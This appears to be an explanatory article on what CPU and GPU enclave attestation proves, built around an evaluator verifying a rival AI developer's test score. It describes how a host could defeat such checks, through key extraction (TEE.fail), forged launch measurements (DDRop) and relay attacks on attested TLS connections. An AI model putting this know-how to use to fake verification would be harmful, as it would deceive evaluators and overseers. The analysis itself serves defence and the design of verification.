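# What remote attestation of CPU and GPU enclaves does and does not prove

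## What an attestation report is and what a verifier wants from it

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence about its hardware and the software it is running. Companies use it before they send medical records or encryption keys to a rented machine. Proposals for checking AI models, and for agreements about AI between rival states, now also rely on it. The evidence is an attestation report, a statement signed by a chip of the firmware, code and settings that went into a protected region of a processor. This region is called an enclave (vendors also say "trusted execution environment"), and the processor shields its memory and code from the operating system and the machine's operator. An enclave can be as small as part of one program or as large as a whole virtual machine. Some recent GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, have a confidential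 mode that makes them enclaves too.

*Intel SGX Explained* defines secure remote computation as running software on a computer that an untrusted party owns, with some guarantee that the owner can neither read the data nor tamper with the work. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones) can read and change what is in memory. Fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would solve the problem with mathematics alone, but at the time of the paper it worked only for a limited family of computations and was impractically slow. With enclaves, the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the machine's owner.

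### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 or 48 bytes long. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a string. In attestation, a measurement is the hash of something the machine loads into the enclave or its firmware. The verifier, the party that receives the report and decides what to believe, already holds a reference value, which is the measurement it expects. If the two match, the machine loaded exactly the file the verifier expected. The hash carries no information about what that file does, so a program with a hidden fault can still match its reference value.

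A digital signature ties the measurement to a particular chip. The chip holds a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced a given signature. The manufacturer issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to one of its genuine chips. The root of trust is the hardware and its secret key, which every later check assumes to be sound. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), describe roots of trust as the components that somebody has to vouch for because the device generates no evidence about them. The Internet Engineering Task Force published RFC 9334 for information, not as a standard, but much of the field has adopted its vocabulary. Red Hat calls the root of trust "a single point of failure for the whole scheme", since a leaked key at the root destroys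 trust in everything above it.

### The enclave products

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program in an enclave, which holds only the private data in a computation and the code that works on it. Costan and Devadas give the example of a service that processes medical images. The code that decrypts, processes and re-encrypts an image goes inside the enclave, and the code that receives and stores the encrypted files stays outside. The untrusted operating system loads the enclave's contents page by page while the processor hashes them. When loading ends, the processor fixes the hash and disables that way of adding pages. A verifier has relatively little code to read, whereas the earliest attestations, from a separate security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), covered all the software on the computer. Costan and Devadas still concluded, of the first version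 of SGX, that a security-conscious developer "cannot in good conscience rely on SGX" for secure remote computation.

Intel's later Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) enclose a whole virtual machine, then called a confidential virtual machine, and encrypt its memory with its own key. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a survey of cloud offerings, reports that TDX records one measurement of the virtual machine's firmware image and initial configuration. Four runtime registers then accumulate later measurements, typically of firmware data, the operating system's kernel, the boot settings, and events that applications choose to log. TDX still relies on an SGX enclave to sign the finished report, and Intel calls the signed result a quote. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), a quote also includes measurements of TDX's own trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware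 and software that must work properly for the protection to hold.

AMD's counterpart, Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), also encloses a virtual machine and has been available on AMD's server processors since 2021. A small security processor on the same chip, which runs independently of the hypervisor, measures the virtual machine at launch and signs the report. Powell (2022), in the AMD slides *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, writes that the design assumes the company running the machine may run a malicious hypervisor, attach malicious devices, or launch the customer's virtual machine from an altered image. The customer relies on that company only to keep the machine running. Eisoldt and colleagues report that the launch measurement typically covers just the virtual firmware, which loads first, and not the operating system or the files on disk. A newer method,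 measured direct boot, adds hashes of the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's start-up options.

NVIDIA introduced confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. In this mode, a firewall stops the rest of the machine from reading a protected region of GPU memory and from using most of the GPU's control registers. NVIDIA has published little about the internals, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs them from patents, open-source driver code and experiments on an H100. To test the firewall, the researchers read the whole 16-megabyte register space from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 positions still returned values. No public document explains what those registers do, so the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them. The GPU's attestation report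 consists of a block of data identifying the driver and firmware versions, and 64 records that each hold the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

Memory and link encryption depend on the GPU generation. On the H100, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), neither the high-bandwidth memory nor the NVLink connections between GPUs are encrypted. The later Blackwell generation encrypts both. For servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA has a separate mode that places all eight GPUs and the four switches between them in one confidential virtual machine. This mode does not encrypt the links, and its attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. On the Blackwell-based B200 and B300 servers, NVIDIA supports up to eight GPUs with encrypted links, and it advertises a version for its Vera Rubin machines that covers a rack of 72 GPUs.

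None of these GPUs can protect a workload without a CPU enclave. NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) requires a processor with Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP or Arm's equivalent. The GPU needs this because its code and data start out in the CPU's memory, and a confidential virtual machine does not let outside devices read its private memory. The virtual machine therefore encrypts whatever it sends and leaves it in a shared area. The GPU copies it from there, decrypts it inside its protected region and computes, and the results come back the same way. The driver inside the virtual machine negotiates the keys for this traffic, and the virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has in effect broken the GPU's protection too.

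A verifier should ask for reports from both the GPU and the CPU enclave paired with it. The GPU report covers the GPU's firmware and configuration and identifies its driver. The program that sends the GPU its work is in the CPU's memory, so only the CPU enclave's measurements can cover it. Intel, whose verification service handles both kinds of evidence, warns that attesting the GPU alone "doesn't provide a complete confidential computing solution".

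### One attestation, step by step

Suppose developer A owns a server with eight GPUs in confidential mode, and evaluator B, in a rival country, has a secret test of what AI models can do. A won't share its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and B won't share its questions. They agree to run the test inside an enclave on A's server, controlled by a test program that both have read. Later, B receives a report along with a claim that A's model scored 71%.

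A is the host, the party that operates the machine and has physical access to it. B is the verifier. The server is quite realistic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that on a well-configured server with eight B200 GPUs under Intel TDX, confidentiality reduced language model throughput by about 1–3% in ordinary use and 10–13% in training. The paper assumes that the protection works, so its results show that A could run such a server with a tolerable loss of throughput, but not whether B should trust it.

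The chip takes the measurement before B requests anything. A's hypervisor copies the initial contents of the confidential virtual machine into memory, and the chip hashes them as they are loaded. On AMD's processors, the security processor adds each page and a description of it to a running hash. A can load any software, but software other than the agreed program will produce a different hash.

B's checking service, software that examines reports on B's behalf, then sends the enclave a nonce, a random number used only to show that the report is new. Software inside the virtual machine passes the nonce to the chip and requests a report. On both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the report has a 64-byte field for data the requester chooses, and the nonce goes there.

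The chip then puts the measurement, the firmware versions, the settings and those 64 bytes into one document and signs it. Each GPU signs its own report. Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in a single request, enough to cover every GPU in A's server.

Costan and Devadas describe a version of this exchange that also sets up an encrypted channel between the verifier and the enclave. The verifier picks a secret number *x* and sends g^*x*, where g is a public number chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out *x* from g^*x*. The enclave picks its own secret *y*, and the chip signs g^*x*, g^*y* and M, the hash of the enclave's initial state, together. The verifier then raises g^*y* to the power *x*, and the enclave raises g^*x* to the power *y*. Both get the same key, K = g^(*xy*), which an eavesdropper who sees both messages cannot compute. The value g^*x* also serves as the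 nonce. Because the signature covers both g^*y* and M, the verifier knows that the key belongs to an enclave that started in state M, and can use K to encrypt data for that enclave alone.

B's checking service then checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and the measurement against the reference value for the agreed test program. It also has other fields to check. Powell's slides pair each field of the AMD report with a question for the verifier, such as whether the settings allow debugging commands or whether the firmware version fixes the vulnerabilities the verifier cares about. For the GPUs, Gu and colleagues describe a program that runs inside the virtual machine, fetches NVIDIA's signed list of permitted values, and checks the records against it.

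B decides whether to trust the other system. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of that system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it, and attestation only supplies evidence for that choice. In the usual cloud arrangement, a key service releases the secrets the enclave needs after a favourable decision. B can do the same by sending the questions encrypted and releasing the key once the report passes. Asad and Grunseid write that a GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Gu and colleagues instead write that the checking program reports its result and the user then chooses whether to switch the GPU to its ready state. If the second account is right, any refusal to use a bad GPU comes from software in the virtual machine, and B has to look for it in the code.

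At this point the model has not received any questions, so a report from before the test cannot contain the score. To connect the 71% to the hardware, the test program has to request another report when it finishes and put a hash of the result, along with a fresh nonce, in the 64-byte space. Powell notes that AMD's firmware copies these bytes into the report and signs it without interpreting them. B then has good evidence that software inside an enclave with the agreed measurement supplied the 71% figure. The signature would still be valid if the program had counted wrongly or used wrong inputs.

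### The roles in RFC 9334

RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) divides attestation into roles, each defined by what it produces and consumes. The main roles apply to A and B as follows.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | Who holds it here |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The confidential virtual machine and the eight GPUs on A's server, with the chips that sign for them |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly | Intel or AMD for the CPU; NVIDIA for the GPUs |
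| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurements | NVIDIA for GPU firmware and driver; for the test program, whoever builds it |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | B's checking service |
| Relying Party | Acts on the result | B |

The RFC uses "Verifier" more narrowly than usual, for the role that only appraises evidence, and calls the party with something at stake the Relying Party. Below, "verifier" has its ordinary sense and means B, and the software is B's checking service. A's server also matches what the RFC calls a composite device. The RFC's example is a large router in which one main slot collects evidence from all the others and passes it on, as the confidential virtual machine does for the eight GPUs.

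The host has no role of its own in this scheme, although A owns the server. Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to hold several roles, and *SoK*, a poster on attestation in confidential computing by Sardar, Fossati and Frost, lists the blurring of role and entity among the RFC's ambiguities. This blurring may be harmless between a company and its cloud supplier, but it can make attestation meaningless between rivals. If A builds the test program and also supplies its reference value, a match proves that A loaded the program it said it would load, but not that this is the program the two sides agreed on. B has to compute the reference value itself, from code it has read.

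The same goes for the checking service. The RFC describes two routes for the evidence, which Microsoft's *Attestation types and scenarios* explains by analogy. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to a checking service, gets back a result, and shows this to whoever asks, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the deciding party receives the evidence and has it checked, as an employer confirms a degree with the university. Red Hat finds the background check generally more useful, notably because it lets the checking side revoke access at any time. B has a stronger reason to prefer it, because it keeps the choice of checking service out of A's hands. Eisoldt and colleagues found that every major cloud provider keeps control of critical parts of the software that customers must trust, and that some intervene in the attestation process itself, although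 the design is meant to leave the provider out. Those providers have a commercial interest in their customers' confidence, whereas A has an interest in a particular score, so B has more reason for caution than their customers do.

### What has to be true for the 71% to count

B can accept the claim that A's model scored 71% on its test only if eight things are true. The table lists each one with what the attestation report contains about it.

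| What has to hold | What the report contains | What B still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine chip signed the report | A signature that B can check against the manufacturer's certificates | Confidence that nobody has extracted a signing key |
| The report is new and comes from this machine | B's nonce; on AMD, in some configurations, a chip identifier | Evidence that the connection ends in the same enclave, and of where the machine is |
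| The measured code is the agreed code | The hash of what loaded at launch | Its own reference value, and a reading of the code |
| The firmware has no known hole | Version numbers | A current list of vulnerable versions |
| Nothing changed after launch | On Intel TDX, runtime registers that software inside the virtual machine fills | A reason to think that the software recorded everything relevant |
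| The arithmetic was right | Nothing | A check on the computation |
| The weights are the ones A uses | Nothing, unless the test program hashes the weights and includes the result | Evidence about what A runs elsewhere |
| The chip is what it seems | Nothing | Evidence about its design, manufacture and handling |

The report contains direct evidence about the signature, freshness, the code and the firmware, but the verifier needs something to compare each piece of evidence with. A version number is useful to a verifier who knows which versions are broken, and a hash is useful to one who has the correct hash. Much of the work of attestation is getting this reference information from a source that the host does not control.

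The report mostly doesn't cover what happened after launch. A verifier can misread the nonce, which shows that the signature is recent but not when the measurement was taken. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in a report may be much older than the signature on them, as when a device measures itself at boot and signs only once a verifier contacts it. If A started the virtual machine in March and B's nonce arrives in June, the report will be fresh but the launch measurement will be three months old.

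The report has no field for whether the arithmetic was correct. An enclave is meant to protect a computation from interference by the host, but a GPU that multiplies wrongly because of a fault will still produce a valid report.

B can learn part of what it wants to know about the weights. The agreed test program could hash the weight file as it loads and include this hash in the 64-byte space beside the score. B would then know which file was tested. No report from this machine can show whether A serves its customers or its own researchers from the same file, because that depends on A's other machines.

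The whole report rests on the assumption that the chip is what it seems, and the research literature openly treats this as an assumption. Eisoldt and colleagues state that they fully trust the design and implementation of the hardware. Gu and colleagues set aside attacks that open the chip's package to probe what is inside, because these are technically difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. These assumptions are sensible for a customer renting servers from a large cloud company. B is in a worse position, because A has the machine and as much time as it likes to attack it. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier might reasonably trust a machine on its own premises and distrust the same model in someone else's hands.

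Vendors' summaries tend not to distinguish these matters. According to NVIDIA's documentation, attestation independently confirms that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". A report can support "authentic" if the root of trust is sound, and "unmodified" for the components the chip measured, as of the time it measured them. It can't support "operating as intended", because no field records what anyone intended the machine to do or whether it is doing that now.

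Since B needs all eight things to hold, modest doubts add up. If B were 95% confident of each, and the doubts were independent, its confidence in the whole claim would be 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%. The doubts are not independent, though, and some are more serious than others. If the GPU multiplies wrongly, only the score is affected. But if A has a signing key, no line of the report can be trusted, because A could sign any measurement, firmware version and score it liked and B would see nothing wrong.

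## Checking that the report was signed by a genuine chip

B's checking service checks the signature first, because the rest of the report can be trusted only if the signature is valid. The service already has the manufacturer's public key but not the public key of the chip in A's server, and a chain of certificates connects the two keys.

A certificate is a public key, together with some facts about it, signed with someone else's private key. The manufacturer uses its private root key, sk₀, to sign a certificate containing pk₁. The holder of sk₁ signs one containing pk₂, and so on down to pkₙ, the public half of the key that signs reports. The checking service verifies the first certificate with the manufacturer's public root key, pk₀, each later certificate with the public key in the one before it, and the report with pkₙ. If every check passes, and nobody can forge a signature without the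 private key, then whoever had skₙ signed the report, and the manufacturer or someone it authorised approved pkₙ. B has to get pk₀ from the manufacturer, because if A supplied it, A could invent a root key and build a chain under it.

### From the report to the root

Intel's chain, which SGX and TDX share, begins with a self-signed root certificate that expires at the end of 2049. According to the certificate specification from Intel (2020), the root key certifies one intermediate authority for multiprocessor machines and another for single-processor machines. The intermediate authority certifies a Provisioning Certification Key, which is unique to the processor or machine and to the versions of its security-critical components. An Intel enclave on A's server uses that key to certify a separate attestation key, which signs the report.

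AMD's chain has one step fewer. Its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a root key that certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's own key. Each chip has a different key for each combination of firmware versions, and this key signs reports directly. AMD also lets cloud providers request an alternative key, which it certifies through a separate intermediate key (*Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition*, 2023). B should ask for reports signed with the chip's own key, because that key's certificate identifies the chip.

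Gu and colleagues traced the chain of five certificates for an NVIDIA H100. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a Device Identity Key into fuses on the chip, where nobody can change it and only the GPU's security processor can access it. The GPU combines this key with hashes of particular firmware to derive the Attestation Key, which signs reports. The lowest certificate contains the public half of the Attestation Key and is signed with the Device Identity Key. The next identifies the device as a genuine NVIDIA GPU and is signed by an NVIDIA authority called the provisioner. The other three are a provisioner certificate, a model certificate and NVIDIA's root certificate.

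The GPU supplies the lowest two certificates, and the driver supplies the other three. An attacker might have altered the driver, so the checking program discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It also queries NVIDIA's servers to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. If A's eight GPUs are H100s, B has to check eight such chains as well as the CPU's.

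### What a valid signature leaves open

If the whole chain is valid, B knows that someone used a private key that the manufacturer had certified for a real chip. This doesn't prove that the chip is in A's server or that the key has never left the chip.

AMD's certificate for a chip contains the product name, the firmware versions and the chip's identifier. Intel's contains identifiers for the processor or machine, version numbers and a few configuration flags. Neither has a field for the chip's owner or location. The only place named in either certificate is Santa Clara, California, where both manufacturers have their headquarters.

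Google publishes the firmware that it loads into its TDX virtual machines. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, points out that anyone could run the same firmware on a TDX machine in a basement. The attestation would look exactly like one from a Google data centre, because Google doesn't add its own signature to confirm the machine's location. ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, concludes more generally in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that evidence of a genuine enclave, by itself, indicates only that some enclave, somewhere, generated the report.

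Copies of the key may also exist outside the chip from the start. AMD generates a chip's certificate on request, even for firmware versions it hasn't released yet, which suggests that it keeps the material from which it can derive each chip's keys. Intel's certificates for machines with several processors include a flag for whether Intel's registration service stores the machine's root keys. The Ritual essay speculates that a government could compel a manufacturer to disclose signing keys. ANSSI counts anyone who can copy keys at the manufacturer, or coerce it, as a separate class of attacker that the vendors' security claims do not cover. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so this worry is greatest for B if A is American.

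### Forged reports from fully updated machines

A host with physical access to a server and control of its operating system can extract the key without the manufacturer's help. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed this in *TEE.fail* by extracting Provisioning Certification Keys from Intel servers that Intel's own checks rated "UpToDate", the status for a fully trusted machine. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, and they judged the work to be within reach of hobbyists. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. According to the Ritual essay, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

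With such a key, A could certify an attestation key it had generated itself and use it to sign a report on an ordinary computer, without an enclave. Every certificate in the chain would be authentic, and A could copy B's nonce into the forged report.

Each of these keys belongs to one processor or machine, but that does little to limit the damage if one leaks. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that a verifier can't tell whether a leaked key produced a report, so a checking service that accepts any genuine Intel chip will accept reports from a single broken one. Keysight was writing on 22 October about earlier attacks on servers with an older type of memory, and noted that these did not directly apply to TDX. Intel published its notice about TEE.fail, which covers its newer servers, six days later.

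Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, with no enclave protection. The GPU's signature was valid, but it came from a chip that wasn't doing the computation. The CPU enclave should have tied the GPU's evidence to the rest of the machine, but the researchers could already forge the CPU enclave's attestation.

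On AMD's latest server processors, the team took signing keys from a cryptographic program running inside a confidential virtual machine. This breaks the secrecy AMD promises, but the poster doesn't report that the team extracted AMD's own attestation key.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, describes a second attack, which got an Intel processor to sign a valid TDX report containing a false launch measurement. The attack does not extract the key from the chip. The attacker starts its own virtual machine, running any software it chooses, and the report contains the measurement of a different, trusted virtual machine. In the example, A could run a test program that always returned 71%, and B would find the hash of the agreed program in the report.

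The parts for one DDRop device cost $159 when the team ordered enough for ten. That figure leaves out research and assembly, but a company that can afford a server with eight GPUs could easily pay for both. The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine once, to install the device. After that, the attacker needs only control of the server's software, which A already has. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe DDRop as the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier ones had only read data.

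B could require TDX's optional, stronger memory protection setting. This would stop some of DDRop's attacks on other people's virtual machines, but it does not stop attackers from falsifying the measurement of a virtual machine they started themselves, and A is in that position.

| | TEE.fail (2025) | DDRop (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Access | Physical access, and control of the operating system | One brief visit, and control of the server's software |
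| Who signs the false report | The attacker, with an extracted key | The genuine chip |
| Result on Intel TDX | Reports with any content the attacker chooses | Valid reports with a false launch measurement |
| Result on AMD SEV-SNP | Keys taken from a program inside a virtual machine | Interference with protected virtual machines; no forged report |
| Result on NVIDIA GPUs | Attestation passed while the work ran unprotected | None reported |

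Neither project shows that anyone has done this secretly in a guarded commercial data centre. That would hardly matter for A, which owns the building and employs the guards.

### Attacks that the vendors exclude

Neither Intel nor AMD treated TEE.fail as a flaw it had to repair, because both consider physical attacks of this type out of scope. Intel wrote in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position, and AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. According to The Hacker News (2025), Intel, AMD and Arm had also called a related attack, reported by another team earlier that year, out of scope.

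An attack is "out of scope" if it falls outside a product's threat model, the list of attackers that its makers undertake to resist. A vendor can still choose to defend against such an attack. In December 2025 AMD released firmware fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access, and described them in its notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* as an extra layer of defence. TEE.fail has no such fix. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory, and they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

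CPU makers do not defend the confidential virtual machine, on which the GPU relies, against a physical attacker. This is easy to overlook in a machine that combines products from two companies. In the GPU threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, the adversary may have physical access to the host, tamper with the connection between CPU and GPU, and even remove the GPU, but may not open the chip's package. A verifier who read only about the GPU would therefore overestimate the security of the whole system.

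ANSSI takes a firmer line than the vendors. It concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough to protect against targeted, active attacks by an administrator who controls the server's software, even though resisting the administrator is the technology's main selling point. It also says that physical attackers, who can get at the server's memory and internal connections, can void every guarantee that attestation provides if they extract keys. It advises anyone worried about such attacks by a cloud provider to move to a provider they trust or to use their own hardware under physical guard. It also notes that no enclave platform of this kind had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

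The agency still recommends confidential virtual machines as an added layer of defence, because they make attacks by other customers and malware harder. Its paper dates from 1 October 2025, four weeks before Intel's and AMD's notices on TEE.fail and almost a year before DDRop, so the recommendation did not depend on either.

### When the host is the party under inspection

For a company renting a server from a large cloud provider, the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is tolerable. The Ritual essay lists Google's armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and notes that an attacker would need a chain of people who knew about the attack. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer who worked on its confidential computing, on why a provider would not order staff to steal from customers: "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".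 It adds that this argument depends on a particular legal and commercial setting and may not hold for a machine in another country.

This doesn't carry over to A and B. Guards would keep an intruder out of a Google data centre, but here the guards work for A, the party that B is checking. A is therefore both of ANSSI's attackers, the administrator and the person with physical access to the server. A may also have its own government's support. If A cheated, the people who knew would be its own employees, so one of them would have to expose it.

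Chuang and colleagues identify the same mismatch in commercial use. Intel and AMD design server enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, but many applications use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator. An AI agreement that accepted attestation reports from the inspected party's own servers would make the same mistake, because the inspected party would be the operator, and the enclaves aren't designed to resist physical attacks by the operator.

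Blockchain networks are the closest thing to a test of this arrangement, because many of them let anyone with a valid attestation join. The Ritual author reviewed how these networks responded to TEE.fail and to WireTap, an attack on older Intel servers from a few weeks earlier. Every network that published a response either already restricted who could operate a machine or began to do so.

### Lists of known chips and guarded premises

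Attestation contains no evidence about who has had the chip, so the available remedies all add some. Chuang and colleagues mention that users can require proof that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept reports only from particular processors that they know to be in safe places. A list of known chips would help B considerably. B could record the identifiers of A's processors during a visit and afterwards reject reports from any others, including reports signed with a key extracted from an unrelated machine. Proof of location would help less, because it would only show that the server is in a building that A controls.

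Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a machine's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The Ritual essay describes this as the most important near-term development, although Intel had not yet released the tools for it when the essay appeared. The endorsement helps a customer who trusts the operator and wants to confirm that a machine is the operator's. Here the operator is A, and B already knows that A has the machine, so the endorsement would help B only if it came from a third party that had taken custody of the server.

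Proof of Cloud, a registry backed by several blockchain projects, comes closer to what B needs because human witnesses visit and confirm that specific hardware is under a specific provider's control. According to the Ritual author, this was the only level in operation, and a level with continuous monitoring was planned. Continuous monitoring matters a great deal because a witness can only vouch for the hardware on the day of the visit, and DDRop's device takes minutes to install.

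Guarded premises would close that gap if B helped guard them. ANSSI's advice to use one's own hardware doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a server on B's premises would put A's weights within reach of B's technicians. A would then have to rely on the same vendors' protection against the same sort of attacker. A neutral site with guards from both sides, or a sealed room at A's site that neither side can enter alone, avoids this. Running the test at several sites under different operators would make a false score harder to sustain, since one honest operator could expose it. But as the Ritual author points out, every additional operator holding A's weights is another place from which they can leak.

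Custody also has to begin before A can take the key, and A already owns the server. Intel's endorsement scheme partly solves this. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, and according to the Ritual essay, reports forged under the old identity should then fail verification against current endorsements. Inspectors could therefore open the machine, check it for added devices, reset it, record the new identifier and start the joint guard then. The essay reports no known equivalent for AMD's processors. If A's server used those, B would be better off if the two sides bought new processors together and guarded them from delivery.

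## Checking that the report is fresh and comes from the machine you are talking to

Once B has checked that the signature is valid, B has to find out when the chip signed the report and whether that chip belongs to the machine that will receive B's questions.

### What the nonce shows

Without a nonce, A could run the agreed program once, save the signed report, and send it again whenever B asked, whatever the server was running by then. B's nonce prevents this attack, called a replay, because the chip signs the nonce together with the rest of the report. A nonce of 32 random bytes has 2^256 possible values, so A can't have collected reports for all of them in advance, and the chip must have signed the report after B sent the nonce.

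If B sends the nonce at 14:00:00 and receives the report at 14:00:02, B knows that a chip signed the report during those two seconds. But a message can go round the world several times in two seconds, so B learns very little from the timing about which chip signed.

B has to choose the nonce itself and never use it twice. If A's software chooses it, A can reuse the nonce from a report it already has.

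### The relay attack

Suppose A has two servers. The front server answers B's connection and runs whatever A likes. The back server runs the agreed test program in a genuine enclave. B sends its nonce to the front server, which passes it to the back server. The chip there signs a fresh report with the right measurement and nonce, and the front server passes the report to B. The signature, nonce and measurement all pass B's checks, although the report covers only the back server and B is connected to the front one. B's list of known chips doesn't help if the back server's chip is on it.

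This is a relay attack, which Bryan Parno described for TPMs in 2008 and named the cuckoo attack. In his version, malware on a user's computer passes the challenge to a TPM in another computer that the attacker controls. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes the same danger for SGX, where a compromised machine claims the properties of a third system that the attacker controls.

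After B receives a good report, it releases the key to its questions, and the front server receives the key. A can then read the questions, train its model on them, and give the questions and the improved model to the back server. The back server would run the test correctly and sign the score of 71%, and every signature in the exchange would be genuine.

A related problem is the diversion attack, which redirects B's connection to a machine other than the one B meant to reach. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving which organisation owns an enclave machine, argues that diversion is a threat only if physical attacks on the other machine are feasible. This may reassure a cloud customer, but A can physically open any machine it owns.

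### Tying the report to the connection

The defence is channel binding, which cryptographically ties the report to the connection it arrives on. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) explains that this is meant to ensure that the party on the connection is the one that was attested.

Most encrypted connections on the internet use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which starts with an exchange of messages called the handshake. In TLS 1.3, the client sends g^*x* and the server replies with g^*y*, so both can compute the secret g^(*xy*), as in the exchange that Costan and Devadas describe. The server then sends its public key in a certificate, a signature made with the matching private key, and a closing message. Both sides derive a key from g^(*xy*) and all the messages so far, and use it to encrypt the application data, which here would be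 B's questions.

An enclave can produce its report at three moments in this process.

Before the TLS handshake, the server can obtain a report covering the public key it will use and put the report in its certificate. The 2018 paper proposed this design, known as RA-TLS, partly because it requires few changes to TLS software. The client can check the report without contacting Intel's attestation service. But the certificate exists before the client connects, so it can't contain the client's nonce. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) list replay and diversion as the weaknesses of this approach in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*.

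The client includes a nonce in its opening handshake message. The server requests a report containing that nonce and sends the report back during the handshake. The client can therefore check the report before it sends any application data, which is why several companies chose this design.

The client and the enclave first complete the handshake. The client then requests a report over the encrypted connection, and the enclave includes in the report a value derived from that connection's secrets.

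A report sent during the handshake can't contain a hash of the key that protects application data, because that key depends on every handshake message up to the server's last one, including the message that contains the report.

### Seven methods that all failed

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors have tested these designs with ProVerif, a program that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes an analysis that found diversion attacks on RA-TLS and on a draft standard for attestation during the handshake. A second project looked for relay attacks on a version of the handshake design with the diversion attack repaired.

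The property it tested is short. For every report *e* and all keys *k* and *k′*:

if the client accepts *e* on a connection with key *k*, and the server issues *e* on a connection with key *k′*, then *k* = *k′*.

In a relay, the property fails because B accepts the report on its connection to the front server, but the back server issued it on a different connection with a different key. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet define three levels of the property, depending on which key it concerns: the shared secret g^(*xy*) at level 1, the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message at level 2, and the key that encrypts the client's application data at level 3. Only level 3 covers the key that would protect B's questions, and a method that reaches it also reaches the lower two.

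The researchers tested seven choices of what to put in the report's 64-byte field. The "early exporter" in the table is a value that both sides compute from the client's opening message.

| Contents of the 64-byte field | Systems using it | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, as first specified | None |
| Client's separate attestation nonce | None listed | None |
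| Early exporter | None listed | 1 |
| Server's public key | None listed | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, the Confidential Computing Consortium's reference implementation, Meta's updated specification | None |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | The draft standard | 1 |

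All seven allow relay attacks, but some are harder to attack than others. If the field holds only a nonce, the attacker just has to forward the nonce and return the report, as A did with its two servers. If the field holds the server's public key, the front server also needs the matching private key from the back server's enclave, because it has to sign part of the handshake with that key.

### What happened to the affected systems

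Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) write in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that they first reported the flaw to a vendor on 7 October 2025. Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in enclaves, published an advisory on 23 March 2026. Three days later the flaw received the number CVE-2026-33697 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

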